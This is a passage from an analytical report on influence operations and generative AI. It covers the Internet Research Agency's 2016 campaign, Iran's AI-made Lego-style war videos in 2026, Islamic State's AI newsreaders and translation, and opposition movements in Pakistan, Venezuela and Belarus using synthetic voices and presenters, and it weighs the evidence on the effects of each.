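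They also persuaded some Americans to act. According to RBC's sources, the company spent almost $80,000 over two years to hire about 100 local activists, who staged some 40 rallies. In May 2016 employees arranged for an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing their "boss" a happy 55th birthday, three days before Prigozhin turned 55. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the campaign "provoked real world events". The campaign changed some people's behavior, although people willing to attend a rally against immigration presumably opposed it already.

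### Why the disguise worked

Twitter could recognize an Islamic State account by what it showed and posted. Supporters used the group's flag and pictures of its leaders so that sympathizers could find them, which also made their accounts easy to report and to detect with software. In the first half of 2017, Twitter suspended nearly 300,000 accounts for promoting terrorism. Its own tools flagged 95% of them, and it closed three quarters of them before their first tweet.

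*Daesh, Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem* describes how some Islamic State supporters tried to hide by locking their accounts, replacing the group's flag with Twitter's default egg picture, and choosing random letters and numbers as names. But they could not recruit publicly while hiding their cause. Conway and colleagues consider a supportive online community almost impossible to maintain without symbols such as the flag.

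The IRA did not have this difficulty, because its message did not depend on the sender's real identity. It ran a page called Secured Borders that campaigned against immigration, as many real Americans did. A moderator reading the page would have found little to distinguish it from theirs. Facebook had to establish who ran the page before removing it for foreign deception, and the IRA had used stolen American identities and rented servers in the United States to hide this. Removing pages on immigration or police violence could also look like taking sides in an American political argument, whereas few people objected when Twitter silenced supporters of Islamic State.

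As a result, the platforms acted late. The American project had started by April 2014, but Facebook, Instagram and Twitter did not suspend 118 of its communities and accounts, which together could reach six million subscribers, until August and September 2017. By then, the election had been over for nine months. Operators linked to the company later tried again with a news site that posed as independent. Facebook removed that network of two pages and 13 accounts in September 2020, while it was still small, but Nimmo, François and colleagues report in *IRA Again* that the removal followed a tip from US law enforcement. An operation without a state's resources could also disguise itself, but it would have to fund the years of preparation.

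### How many people it reached

The most famous figure about the IRA, from Facebook's testimony to Congress, is that its posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users. According to PBS's *Russia-linked posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users* (2017), 120 pages published more than 80,000 posts, or about 700 a week over the 27 months from June 2015 to August 2017. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore et al., 2025) cites a peak of almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, from a team of 400.

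ITPro's *126 million US citizens 'may have seen Russian Facebook posts'* reports Facebook's testimony that 126 million people could have seen at least one of the Russian posts over about two years. Many of them may have scrolled past it. Facebook also said the posts made up about one in 23,000 on the site. Even that small a share could reach so many people once because Facebook was so large.

Clicks were rare as well. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) used browsing data from 2017, after the election, and found that on an average day about one internet user in 40,000 clicked on something the company had published. These users were not noticeably more likely to go on to extreme news sites or political donation pages in the same browsing session.

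### Looking for an effect on votes

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared the posts people might have seen with their later views. They used 1,496 American Twitter users' answers to surveys in April 2016 and just before the November election, and to a later question about how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these users followed and identified the IRA's posts using a list that Twitter had released.

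An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from the Internet Research Agency (IRA) in the eight months before the 2016 election. But 1% of the survey respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures. Most of the tweets reached respondents through retweets by ordinary users. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already favored Donald Trump.

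The researchers then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their minds more between April and November. They found no meaningful link with opinions on eight policy issues, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with votes. Their central estimate was a 0.18-percentage-point drop in Trump's vote among respondents due to exposure, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Since only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, even the top of that range would come to less than 0.2 points across the electorate, which is smaller than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

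This makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, Eady and colleagues could exclude a change of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so people who followed accounts that shared such material may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. The data also show only which tweets were available in a person's feed, not which ones the person read.

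The study does not cover Facebook and Instagram, where the company was also active, or the separate hacking of political opponents. Because the tweets went mainly to strong Republicans, the study cannot show how undecided voters would have responded to them, and its result is a poor guide to a future operation with better targeting.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about whether Russia had decided the election gave people a reason to distrust elections, and may have made some more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Eady and colleagues did not measure these effects, but if they are right, the company benefited from being discovered, and the headlines about 126 million users spread its message further after the platforms had removed its accounts.

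## Iran's Lego-style videos in the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A week later, a small Tehran outlet called Explosive Media began publishing animated videos in which figures that look like Lego toys fight the war. Lego had no part in the videos, and their makers used AI for the pictures and the English rap songs. In one video, a plastic Donald Trump holds up a sign reading "VICTORY!" while his pants burn. In another, missiles carry dedications to Hiroshima and to Flight 655, the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

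The videos are the strongest recent evidence for the view that AI makes weak and strong actors more equal. *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, an essay by Sima Aghazadeh for the NUS Middle East Institute, makes that case in full. Iran cannot match American or Israeli military power and is often isolated diplomatically, so it competes for opinion instead. Fewer than ten young Iranians made the clips with publicly available AI models and apps, and people around the world watched and shared them. The makers knew American pop culture well, while much Western thinking about Iran still relies on stereotypes such as the angry cleric. The essay concludes that "a relatively resource-constrained state can win the propaganda war".

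### The switch of 7 March

RRM Canada, a unit of the Canadian foreign ministry, monitors foreign influence operations. Its report *Explosive Media* is the most detailed history of the outlet of the same name, and traces it to 25 June 2025, when it opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram. The outlet's first videos, which few people watched, were one-minute commentaries in Farsi, with human hosts, on that month's twelve-day war. On 7 March 2026 it switched to English and AI animation, and its audience grew quickly. It then opened accounts on TikTok and six other services.

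RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw one of the Lego-style videos in March, and that the true number was probably 200 million. Accounts located in Russia or Iran produced only about 4 million of the views, or less than 5%. Russian and Iranian state media promoted the first video on X within 12 hours of its release, but RRM Canada believes they contributed little after that. It says the videos were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026.

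These figures are uncertain. RRM Canada calls the 83 million "users" in one place and "total views" in another. If these are views, someone who watched twenty clips was counted twenty times, and the number of viewers was well below 83 million. The higher estimate of 200 million allows for videos that platforms had removed, but RRM Canada does not explain how it calculated that number. Its chart of views covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but not X, where Iranian officials were very active.

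The 5% figure has a similar weakness. AFP's *With Legos, trolling and Twain, Iran pushes war narrative on social media* (2026) reports that Iran has blocked X and most of its competitors for years. People there therefore need a VPN, software that can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Germany. Iran's embassies also post from abroad. The figure makes it unlikely that openly Russian and Iranian accounts spread most of the content, but it cannot show how much of the remaining engagement was organic.

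### A billion views from 41 accounts

An even larger number, over a billion views, comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. ISD found two groups of pro-Iranian accounts on X, with 23 and 18 members, and added up the views of their posts about the war. RRM Canada cites the total as if it were an estimate of the views that Iran's AI-driven operations, including cartoons in the style of Minecraft and Pixar, gained in the first month of the war.

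Many of those posts needed no AI. The most popular one in the larger network, with more than 16 million views, named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that Iran had closed. The networks also shared AI-generated footage of missile strikes and captured American soldiers, and some Lego-style clips. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat reposted material from the larger network, but ISD found no other sign that a state was behind either network, and the operators may simply have wanted money. The billion views therefore measure pro-Iranian content on X, and it is unclear how much of it Iran paid for or directed.

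The networks show that a small number of accounts can reach a large audience when a platform allows it. Islamic State's supporters had at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in 2014 and struggled to keep them. The larger of the two pro-Iranian networks had 23 accounts with just under a million followers between them, yet averaged 27.6 million views a day. Many of the accounts had the blue check mark that X sells with its subscriptions. They reposted one another constantly, and X's "For You" feed recommended them to users who did not follow them. ISD attributes part of the networks' success to looser rules than pro-Russian networks faced at the start of the war in Ukraine. X later removed many of the accounts, although it may not have known that they belonged to networks.

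Iran's diplomats also changed their style. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) tracked about 150 official Iranian accounts on X for the 50 days before and after the war began. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in Tajikistan posted an AI video of Jesus slapping Trump into a pit of fire, which received 24.1 million views. A separate count by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, has a lower total over a longer period because it includes only embassies and consulates (*Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X*, 2026).

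| What the researchers counted | Accounts | Period in 2026 | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive Media's Lego-style videos (RRM Canada) | Not stated | March | At least 83 million |
| Two pro-Iranian networks on X (ISD) | 41 | 28 February to 27 March | Over 1.1 billion |
| Iranian officials and embassies on X (Sikora and Bodnar) | About 150 | 28 February to 18 April | 896 million |
| Iranian embassies and consulates on X (ASL19) | 98 | 28 February to 10 May | 597 million |

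The rows overlap because embassies reposted other accounts' material and many people saw several kinds of post. None of the totals measures how many Americans watched.

### Who is behind Explosive Media

Explosive Media has described itself as independent and asked its audience for donations in cryptocurrency. According to The Jerusalem Post, a spokesman who goes by "Mr Explosive" had called the group "totally independent" in earlier interviews, but he admitted under questioning by the BBC in April 2026 that the Iranian government was a "customer". He also said that it was "honorable to work for the homeland".

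By the end of November he was again stressing the group's independence. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language news article, summarizes his interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He said that the government did not run the group and that the group earned money by selling and licensing its music. He also claimed that a member of the US military was donating part of a monthly salary, but he is the only source for this.

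Canada's evidence concerns a man who resembles the host of more than twenty of the early Farsi videos. Instagram listed him as a collaborator on a Lego-style video of 17 March 2026, a listing he would have had to approve. In 2024 he had worked on social media for the failed presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025 he appeared on a Telegram account belonging to Jalili and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. RRM Canada concludes that the outlet is "likely linked" to Jalili. The evidence shows that Jalili's circle knew the outlet and advertised it, but not that Jalili ordered or paid for the videos.

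Internet access is a simpler clue to whether the government supports the videos' makers. Iran imposed a near-total blackout at the start of the war and let only selected government supporters online, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS told the Associated Press (carried in Fortune, 2026) that anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reasons that the authorities would already have shut Explosive Media down if they did not support it.

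It is hard to call Explosive Media a non-state actor, because it can publish only because the state lets it, and the state pays for some of its work. It may still have a good deal of creative freedom, since selling videos to a government does not prove that the government decides what is in them. It looks like a contractor, as the Internet Research Agency was. Its success therefore shows something about what a weak state can do with a small firm, but very little about what a group without a state could do.

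Someone closer to a non-state actor was making similar videos in the United States. mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026), an Israeli article relaying a New York Post report, describes a former nurse from Milwaukee who calls himself a "Lego journalist". He had nearly 160,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok, and one of his recent videos had passed 100,000 views. That is a respectable audience for one person with no newsroom, but it is tiny compared with the audience Explosive Media reached using the same format.

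The state had also been preparing for years before the sudden switch. Narges Bajoghli, an expert on Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, told To Vima that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's dominant military and political force, began investing in media production companies about a decade ago to make content that younger foreigners would like. Older officials resisted the new style until the war killed many of them. A cost estimate that counted only ten people and some AI subscriptions would leave out this earlier investment.

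### AI was one of several changes

Explosive Media failed without AI before 7 March and succeeded with it afterwards, but AI was not the only change. The outlet also switched from Farsi to English and from commentary to mockery. Its subject changed too, from a twelve-day war to a much larger one in which the United States fought from the first day and fuel prices rose around the world. Any of these changes could have increased its audience, and nobody has tested them separately.

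News organizations also helped spread the videos. The BBC, CNN and the New York Times reported on them, and the British channel GB News shared one on TikTok, where it drew many views. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the coverage "almost certainly" increased attention and indirectly reinforced the message, even though many reports treated the videos mainly as a novelty. Because the novelty will fade, the next group to make Lego-style videos will probably get less coverage.

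The embassy accounts give a rough idea of how far an audience could grow without AI animation. Their output rose from about 10,500 posts before the war to 40,000 during it, and total views rose from 55 million to 896 million. Views per post rose from about 5,200 to 22,400, so in proportional terms, roughly half of the growth came from posting more and half from getting more views per post. Some of the most-viewed posts used AI video, including a spoof pop song by a German content creator that got 8.8 million views, but a four-word joke, "We've lost the keys", got 6.9 million.

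The war clearly drew people in. ASL19 found that engagement with the embassies peaked in early April, when Trump was threatening Iran's infrastructure. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain such large gains, and they are probably right, because other embassies have posted through wars without becoming famous. They credit the switch to jokes and pop culture. Some of the gains may last. The embassy in South Africa had roughly 4,000 followers before the war and more than 150,000 fifty days later, so its next post will start with a much larger audience.

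AI's clearest contribution was speed. Lego-style propaganda predates the war (404 Media, 2026). In 2020 China released a short film that used toy figures to mock America's response to Covid. Large states could always pay for animation, but generative AI let a group of fewer than ten people produce it, with songs in a foreign language, while the events were still in the news. The Jerusalem Post says the group published nearly every day, although Small Wars Journal counts only about ten Lego-style videos.

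AI probably let a small team carry out a good idea in time. It is much harder to credit AI with the idea's popularity, because the Milwaukee nurse and Revayat-e Fath, a state-linked Iranian producer that also made Lego videos, had the same kind of tools and neither became nearly as well known.

### American opinion was already against the war

The videos told Americans that their president was losing a war he had started for Israel's benefit, or to distract them from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Support for the war fell a little after 7 March, as it should have if the videos persuaded people, but most of the opposition existed before the videos appeared.

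YouGov (2026) polled Americans from 20 to 23 February, before the first strike, and found 49% against attacking Iran and 27% in favor. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews polls from the war's first two months. Americans have often rallied behind their president at the start of a conflict, but this time no majority did. In a CNN poll that ended on 1 March, six days before the first Lego-style video, 60% disapproved of the decision to use force. The most favorable early result, from Fox News, was an even split.

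Support then drifted downward. YouGov measured it at 35% in mid-March and 31% on 20 April, using slightly different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that views on whether the United States had been right to attack held steady between late March and late April. In late July, Quinnipiac University found 60% against the war and 30% for it, and AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) found that 64% thought it had not been worth fighting. In a later summary, YouGov also reported that support had changed little since early March.

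The videos could therefore have shifted opinion by a few points at most, and any such shift would also reflect everything else that happened. Two thirds of Americans expected gas prices to get worse, and majorities expected a long war and thought that Trump had no clear plan. Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that majority attitudes "were in place almost immediately". The videos' audience also largely agreed with their message about Israel already. In a poll of 6 to 8 March, when the first video was at most a day old, 56% said that the war benefited Israel more than the United States. The Institute for Middle East Understanding, which has a stake in the issue, sponsored that poll.

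Iran may have wanted to improve its own image as much as to weaken support for the war. Sikora and Bodnar write that online audiences who had once seen Iran as a villain increasingly saw it as an underdog, and they call this arguably Iran's most notable win in the war. Their evidence is engagement, which includes people who shared a video because it was funny but thought no better of the Iranian government.

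One opinion poll is weak evidence that the Lego-style videos improved Iran's image among American voters. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that in a May survey of 1,000 registered voters, the share calling Iran an enemy had fallen by roughly 15 points since the conflict began. But the shares for Russia and China had fallen by about as much, and the videos can hardly have improved China's image. A broader change in how Americans saw the world, or a difference between the surveys, is a better explanation.

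Nobody appears to have published an experiment using the Iranian videos. The closest test is a foreign policy survey experiment, *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*. The researchers expected an AI-generated video to produce stronger feelings and change policy views more than written versions of the same material. It did no better than a long plain text and slightly worse than text with pictures. But participants had to watch or read whatever they were given, whereas a funny video's main advantage is that people choose to watch it.

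The videos could also have strengthened views that people already held. Aghazadeh notes that other political movements borrowed the clips, and American protesters, who presumably opposed Trump already, used the imagery at demonstrations against him. There is no sign that the videos affected American policy. The United States imposed a naval blockade on 13 April, and fighting intensified again in July, while most of the public opposed the war throughout. However, the polls cover only Americans, and many viewers must have lived in other countries, where the videos could have had more influence on people who knew less about Iran.

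### The White House made videos too

The American government was publishing its own war videos at the same time. The best-known ones combined footage of air strikes with clips from films and the game Call of Duty, so they relied more on editing than on AI, though the White House has also used AI-generated images. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the videos had generated more than 2 billion impressions "over the past few days".

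If that is accurate, the White House reached in days more than twice what Iran's official accounts reached on X in 50 days. The comparison is unreliable, because an impression may only mean that a video appeared on a screen, and the figure comes from the White House itself. The National (2026), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reports that Explosive Media's videos received significantly more shares and engagement than the American ones. Both claims may be true, since the White House can get almost anything seen through its huge following and constant news coverage, while Explosive Media relied on strangers liking its videos enough to share them.

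The two sides also aimed their videos at different audiences. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, told 404 Media that the White House videos resembled the private jokes of a group chat, meant to hold supporters together. Many of the videos made sense only to players of particular games. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, similarly told RTÉ that the American effort resembled a domestic political campaign, while Iran was fighting "a global war".

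Iran succeeded with foreign audiences partly because the White House chose to make its videos for Americans and barely competed for influence abroad. With its money and film industry, the United States could make funny videos for foreigners if it wanted to, but they might not work, because mockery suits an underdog.

In *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence center that dealt with foreign influence, explains why Washington found the campaign hard to answer. Officials can expose or sanction a hidden operation, such as the fake journalists Iran has also used, but an embassy that posts jokes under its own name has little to hide. Labels for deceptive AI content do not help when everyone can see that the soldiers are toys. Officials also cannot fact-check a joke, and a superpower looks rattled if it protests about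 toy figures. In 2025, the United States had also closed some of its offices for countering foreign propaganda.

### Banned on YouTube, protected in Tehran

YouTube closed Explosive Media's channel in April 2026. A spokesman for the group told Al Jazeera that Google, YouTube's owner, had cited "promoting violence" as the reason. He argued that toy animations were not violent. Iran's foreign ministry publicly condemned the ban, which was unusual support for a supposedly independent studio. RRM Canada reports that other platforms also frequently removed the videos.

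The bans seem to have had much less effect than Twitter's campaign against Islamic State. Politico reported that one re-uploaded copy reached 2 million views and that the removal had only increased interest. No published count compares the videos' total audience before and after the bans, so the group may still have lost some viewers. But by April the clips no longer depended on Explosive Media's accounts, because news channels, embassies and ordinary users had posted copies and imitators were making their own. As with Khomeini's cassettes, removing one copy did not remove the rest. The videos' jokes about Trump also resemble what millions of Americans post every day, which Islamic State's videos did not.

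Inside Iran, the government had far more control over what people could see and say. It had already restricted the internet earlier in 2026 during its crackdown on protests, which ASL19 describes as the deadliest in the country's recent history. It imposed the wartime shutdown on 28 February. Over the next ten weeks, Iranian missions published more than 42,600 posts on X, over half of them in English, while most Iranians could not use the site. Millions were still offline or under heavy restrictions in May.

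The shutdown made the contest very uneven. Iran's government could reach Americans through American platforms, but Americans and Iranian exiles had few ways to reach people in Iran. Iranians at home who opposed the government also could not easily give foreign audiences their side. Aghazadeh observes that the videos drew attention away from Iran's own record of torture and killing, which witnesses inside the country could have described. The videos may have narrowed the influence gap between Iran and the United States, but the shutdown widened the gap between the Iranian state and its opponents at home, who in principle had the same AI tools but needed the government's permission to upload anything.

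## Armed groups and opposition movements

Unlike Explosive Media, which can publish because the Iranian state lets it, armed groups and opposition movements usually face a state that wants to silence them. They could therefore gain more from a tool that replaces studios, translators and presenters. Several have used generative AI in this way since 2023. It has helped some keep publishing, but there is little sign that it has won any of them new followers.

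### Islamic State's newsreaders

Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in 2019 and now consists of regional branches and a loose network of online supporters. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, date the network's first experiments with generative AI to about 2023, when supporters began adding AI-made pictures to their posts. In August 2023, Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that advises supporters on technology, published tips on using ChatGPT safely. It published a guide to AI tools in April 2025, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology.

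In March 2024, Islamic State gunmen killed more than 130 people at Crocus City Hall, a Moscow concert venue. A supporter then circulated a video bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader celebrated the attack in Arabic. Similar bulletins followed in May, after attacks in Afghanistan. One announced the killing of four people in Bamiyan, three of them Spanish tourists. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that the newsreader in that bulletin spoke Pashto and looked like someone from the area.

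Some supporters objected to using tools that unbelievers had trained on their own data. Later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living creatures. The format never became routine. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that extremists still made most of their propaganda with ordinary audio, video and image tools, and that most of the AI material came from Islamic State's supporters rather than its official media.

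The Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province, has promoted AI most openly. In June 2025 its English-language magazine called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The magazine soon withdrew the ruling as a mistake, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but left the rest of the article in circulation. Broekaert and Clarke used a detection program to check a passage that urged readers to adopt AI, and the program rated it as entirely AI-written. The magazine's suggestions included using a chatbot to come up with a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that the writers had only a shallow understanding of AI.

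### Translation into neglected languages

Translation is probably the most practical benefit so far. In May 2025 GNET observed it on a chat server run by and for Islamic State supporters. A user posted one of more than seventy videos of Arabic recitations that a pro-Islamic State media house had produced since February 2024, and the video was then translated with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, has also used AI to translate its messages into several languages, according to a July 2025 United Nations report cited by terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch in Asia Times.

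Posting in more languages can help a group more than posting more often in Arabic or English, because platforms moderate some languages much less carefully. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) examined 500 pro-Islamic State accounts, channels and websites during one month in winter 2025–26. The Facebook accounts posted in Arabic, Pashto, Bengali, Amharic, Somali and Swahili. Those in Bengali got the most engagement for unaltered Islamic State videos and seemed to face less moderation than the others. On TikTok, four linked accounts appeared to have survived by posting in Kurdish.

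AI may not have produced any of this. One Telegram channel offered 389 old Islamic State videos with Bengali subtitles, but a few volunteers could have written those subtitles. Machine translation mainly helps a group that wants to reach a neglected language community but has nobody who speaks the language.

### Larger audiences, mostly for old videos

Islamic State's online audience has recovered since the years of mass suspensions. For *Forgetting the basics?*, McCafferty (2026) identified 158 Facebook accounts in January 2026 that supported the group, all of which were still active in March. They had 375,788 followers in total, an average of 2,378 each, though many people may have followed several of the accounts. On Twitter in 2017, half of the group's supporters had 14 followers or fewer. The two figures are not directly comparable because McCafferty deliberately picked prolific accounts.

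McCafferty blames weaker moderation. The accounts displayed the group's flag, used well-known slogans and shared official videos that Facebook's existing tools should have recognized. Ayad also found higher engagement than ISD had recorded before, but considered the cause unclear. In 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), Ayad pointed to cuts in the platforms' safety teams. One of the largest Telegram channels in Ayad's sample, with more than 286,000 subscribers, got its audience without AI, when a pro-Islamic State news outlet took over a channel that had documented a married couple's life.

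The view counts make it possible to compare AI-made material with ordinary propaganda, if only roughly.

| Material | Videos | Views | Average per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of official videos from one Bengali-language Facebook account (Ayad) | 8 | 359,000 | 45,000 |
| Clips, mostly of official videos, from one Facebook outlet (Ayad) | 126 | Over 600,000 | 4,800 |
| AI cartoon versions of official propaganda from one account (ISD) | 25 | Over 137,000 | 5,500 |
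| AI-made jihadist videos from 71 TikTok accounts (ISD) | 150 | Over 5.4 million | 36,000 |

Cartoon versions of official propaganda got about as many views as one Facebook outlet's largely unaltered clips, and far fewer than the Bengali account got. Supporters can therefore find large audiences without AI. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from AI, however, because the platforms and dates differ and researchers notice successful accounts more easily than failed ones.

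The TikTok videos did better, but many of their makers were not working for Islamic State. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes clips that put attackers and ideologues into football crowds, dance routines and DJ sets. The most popular ones featured the organizer of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people. ISD divides the makers into supporters of jihadist groups, people who admire mass killers and mock Christian victims, and trolls who want attention. One video, which no jihadist media office would have approved, seated the Sri Lankan bomber beside the far-right gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and drew 187,000 views.

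ISD set out to show how little control jihadist groups have over this younger generation. The clips keep the group's attacks famous but contain little about its goals. That may matter less than it seems, because violence itself can attract the youngest recruits, with ideology playing a smaller part, according to a UN monitoring team cited by ISD. On 2 September 2026, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active, but all had disappeared by 8 September, when ISD published its findings.

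### Al-Qaeda, Hamas and the Houthis

Al-Qaeda's network has used AI less visibly than Islamic State. In 2023 its supporters were already circulating pictures that looked AI-made, and in 2024 a linked group published a guide to chatbots. According to Fortune (2025), US lawmakers heard in late 2025 that al-Qaeda and Islamic State had both held AI workshops for supporters. Wells nevertheless found only isolated examples of AI-generated al-Qaeda material. Harmouch argues that the movements differ because Islamic State rewards whoever produces a visible effect quickly, while al-Qaeda plans for a war lasting decades and vets its messages. Some posts on al-Qaeda-linked channels argued that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance.

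The evidence on Hamas and the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, is much thinner. A study by MEMRI (2025), an institute that monitors jihadist media, lists both as users of AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025), written for an Israeli security think tank, describes Hamas as experimenting with AI and the Houthis' adoption as limited. It gives no figures for either group's audience.

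A taunt by Hamas's spokesman, who said that Israeli soldiers wore diapers, suggests how AI can help a message spread. The Iranian general Qassem Soleimani had made a similar remark about American soldiers in a 2017 interview, but it reached few people. According to GNET (2024), the Hamas version reached a broad audience through TikTok and YouTube clips, AI-made pictures and faked recordings in which Israeli commanders seemed to confirm it. AI may not explain all of the difference, because the war in Gaza also drew far more attention to the Hamas taunt than Soleimani's interview received.

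### No evidence of added recruits

No study has shown that AI brought any of these groups additional recruits. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-made propaganda and translation had enlarged audiences, increased recruitment or led more people toward violence. Wells saw no surge in extremist material and no sign that AI-made propaganda appealed to people more. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

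Recruitment is secret, and people who join an armed group rarely name one video as the reason, so a small effect of AI on recruitment could easily go unnoticed. Broekaert and Clarke add that a handful of extra recruits can be enough for a deadly attack. Armed groups use AI for more than publicity. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, which indicate that AI has become part of how the organization works. Wells's account of slow, scattered adoption may therefore be out of date for some groups, but the interviews do not show that AI persuaded more people to join.

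Armed groups have gained little from AI tools, even though the tools are cheap and easy to use, and the reason is unclear. Wells compares these groups with organized criminals, who adopted AI much faster and clearly profited from it, especially in fraud. Lack of skill or money is therefore a poor explanation. Content moderation is also a poor explanation, since it is unlikely to be stopping AI-made propaganda when so much ordinary propaganda gets through.

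A better explanation may be that a swindler has to deceive a victim only once, while an armed group needs its followers to trust it for years. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in a West Point counterterrorism journal, discusses two risks that earlier researchers identified. Relying on AI can damage a group's standing with its supporters, and it can make the group's material seem fake. Both risks are greater for religious movements, whose authority rests on scripture and scholars. The complaints about AI newsreaders fit this explanation.

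According to the same article, only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet in 2025. Armed groups there recruit mainly among people who are offline and unlikely to see an AI-made video. To reach people who are online, these groups have to compete with everyone else, who are also publishing more.

### A speech from prison

An opposition party does not govern, so its influence over voters in its own country counts as influence power in the sense used here. The best-known case of such a party using AI is in Pakistan. Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison when campaigning began for the February 2024 election. The authorities prevented his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, from holding most of its rallies, and television channels avoided his name.

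On 17 December 2023 the party held a rally online. Khan had passed notes to his lawyers, and aides turned them into a speech in his style. ElevenLabs software then read the speech in a copy of his voice for about four minutes, over old footage of him. A caption labelled the voice as AI-generated. The internet monitor NetBlocks reported disruptions to social media platforms across Pakistan during the broadcast.

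The government suspended mobile phone service on election day. Candidates loyal to Khan, who had to run as independents, still won more seats than any single party, and his party released another AI-voiced speech in which he claimed victory. Two rival parties led the next government, and Khan stayed in prison. That same month Pakistan blocked X and kept it blocked for more than a year.

A spokesman could have read Khan's notes aloud for free. The copied voice made it feel as if Khan himself were present, which the government had imprisoned him partly to prevent. It is impossible to say whether the voice also added votes, because Khan was already very popular, and the prison sentences that courts gave him just before the vote may have stirred his supporters more than any speech. The method also had a drawback, because followers who have learned to accept a synthetic voice from their party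 are a little easier to fool with a forged one. Shortly before election day, faked recordings spread in which party leaders seemed to call for a boycott.

Islamic State's supporters have gone further by using AI to recreate dead leaders. Ayad told 404 Media about a video in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who died in 2019, delivers speeches again. Unlike Khan, al-Baghdadi cannot approve the words that the software speaks for him, so a rival faction could just as easily make him endorse its own side.

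### Presenters and a candidate whom police cannot arrest

In Venezuela, news outlets used AI-generated presenters so that their reporters did not have to appear on screen. After the presidential election of July 2024, which Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won despite strong evidence that he had lost, the government arrested more than 2,000 people, including journalists. In August, a group of Venezuelan outlets coordinated by the Colombia-based organization Connectas began publishing a news program called Operación Retuit. Reporters from these outlets wrote and checked the news, and two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama (roughly "the buddy" and "the girl"), delivered it.

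The presenters protected reporters from being recognized in the videos, but not sources or reporters whom the police already knew. The government could restrict the channels that carried the program instead of answering it directly, and had blocked X earlier that August. Maduro's side had also used the technology first. In early 2023, state television broadcast clips in which AI-generated presenters, posing as journalists from an international news channel, denied that the economy was in trouble. Both sides could buy synthetic presenters, but only the government had a television network and a police force.

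Before the Belarusian parliamentary election of February 2024, the exiled opposition led by Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya presented a chatbot named Yas Gaspadar as a candidate. It was based on OpenAI's technology and let people ask about politics without exposing a real candidate to danger. It was never on the ballot. Only four parties, all loyal to President Alexander Lukashenko, were allowed to run, and loyalists took all 110 seats. The chatbot's audience was still at risk, because Belarusians could go to jail for following opposition channels online.

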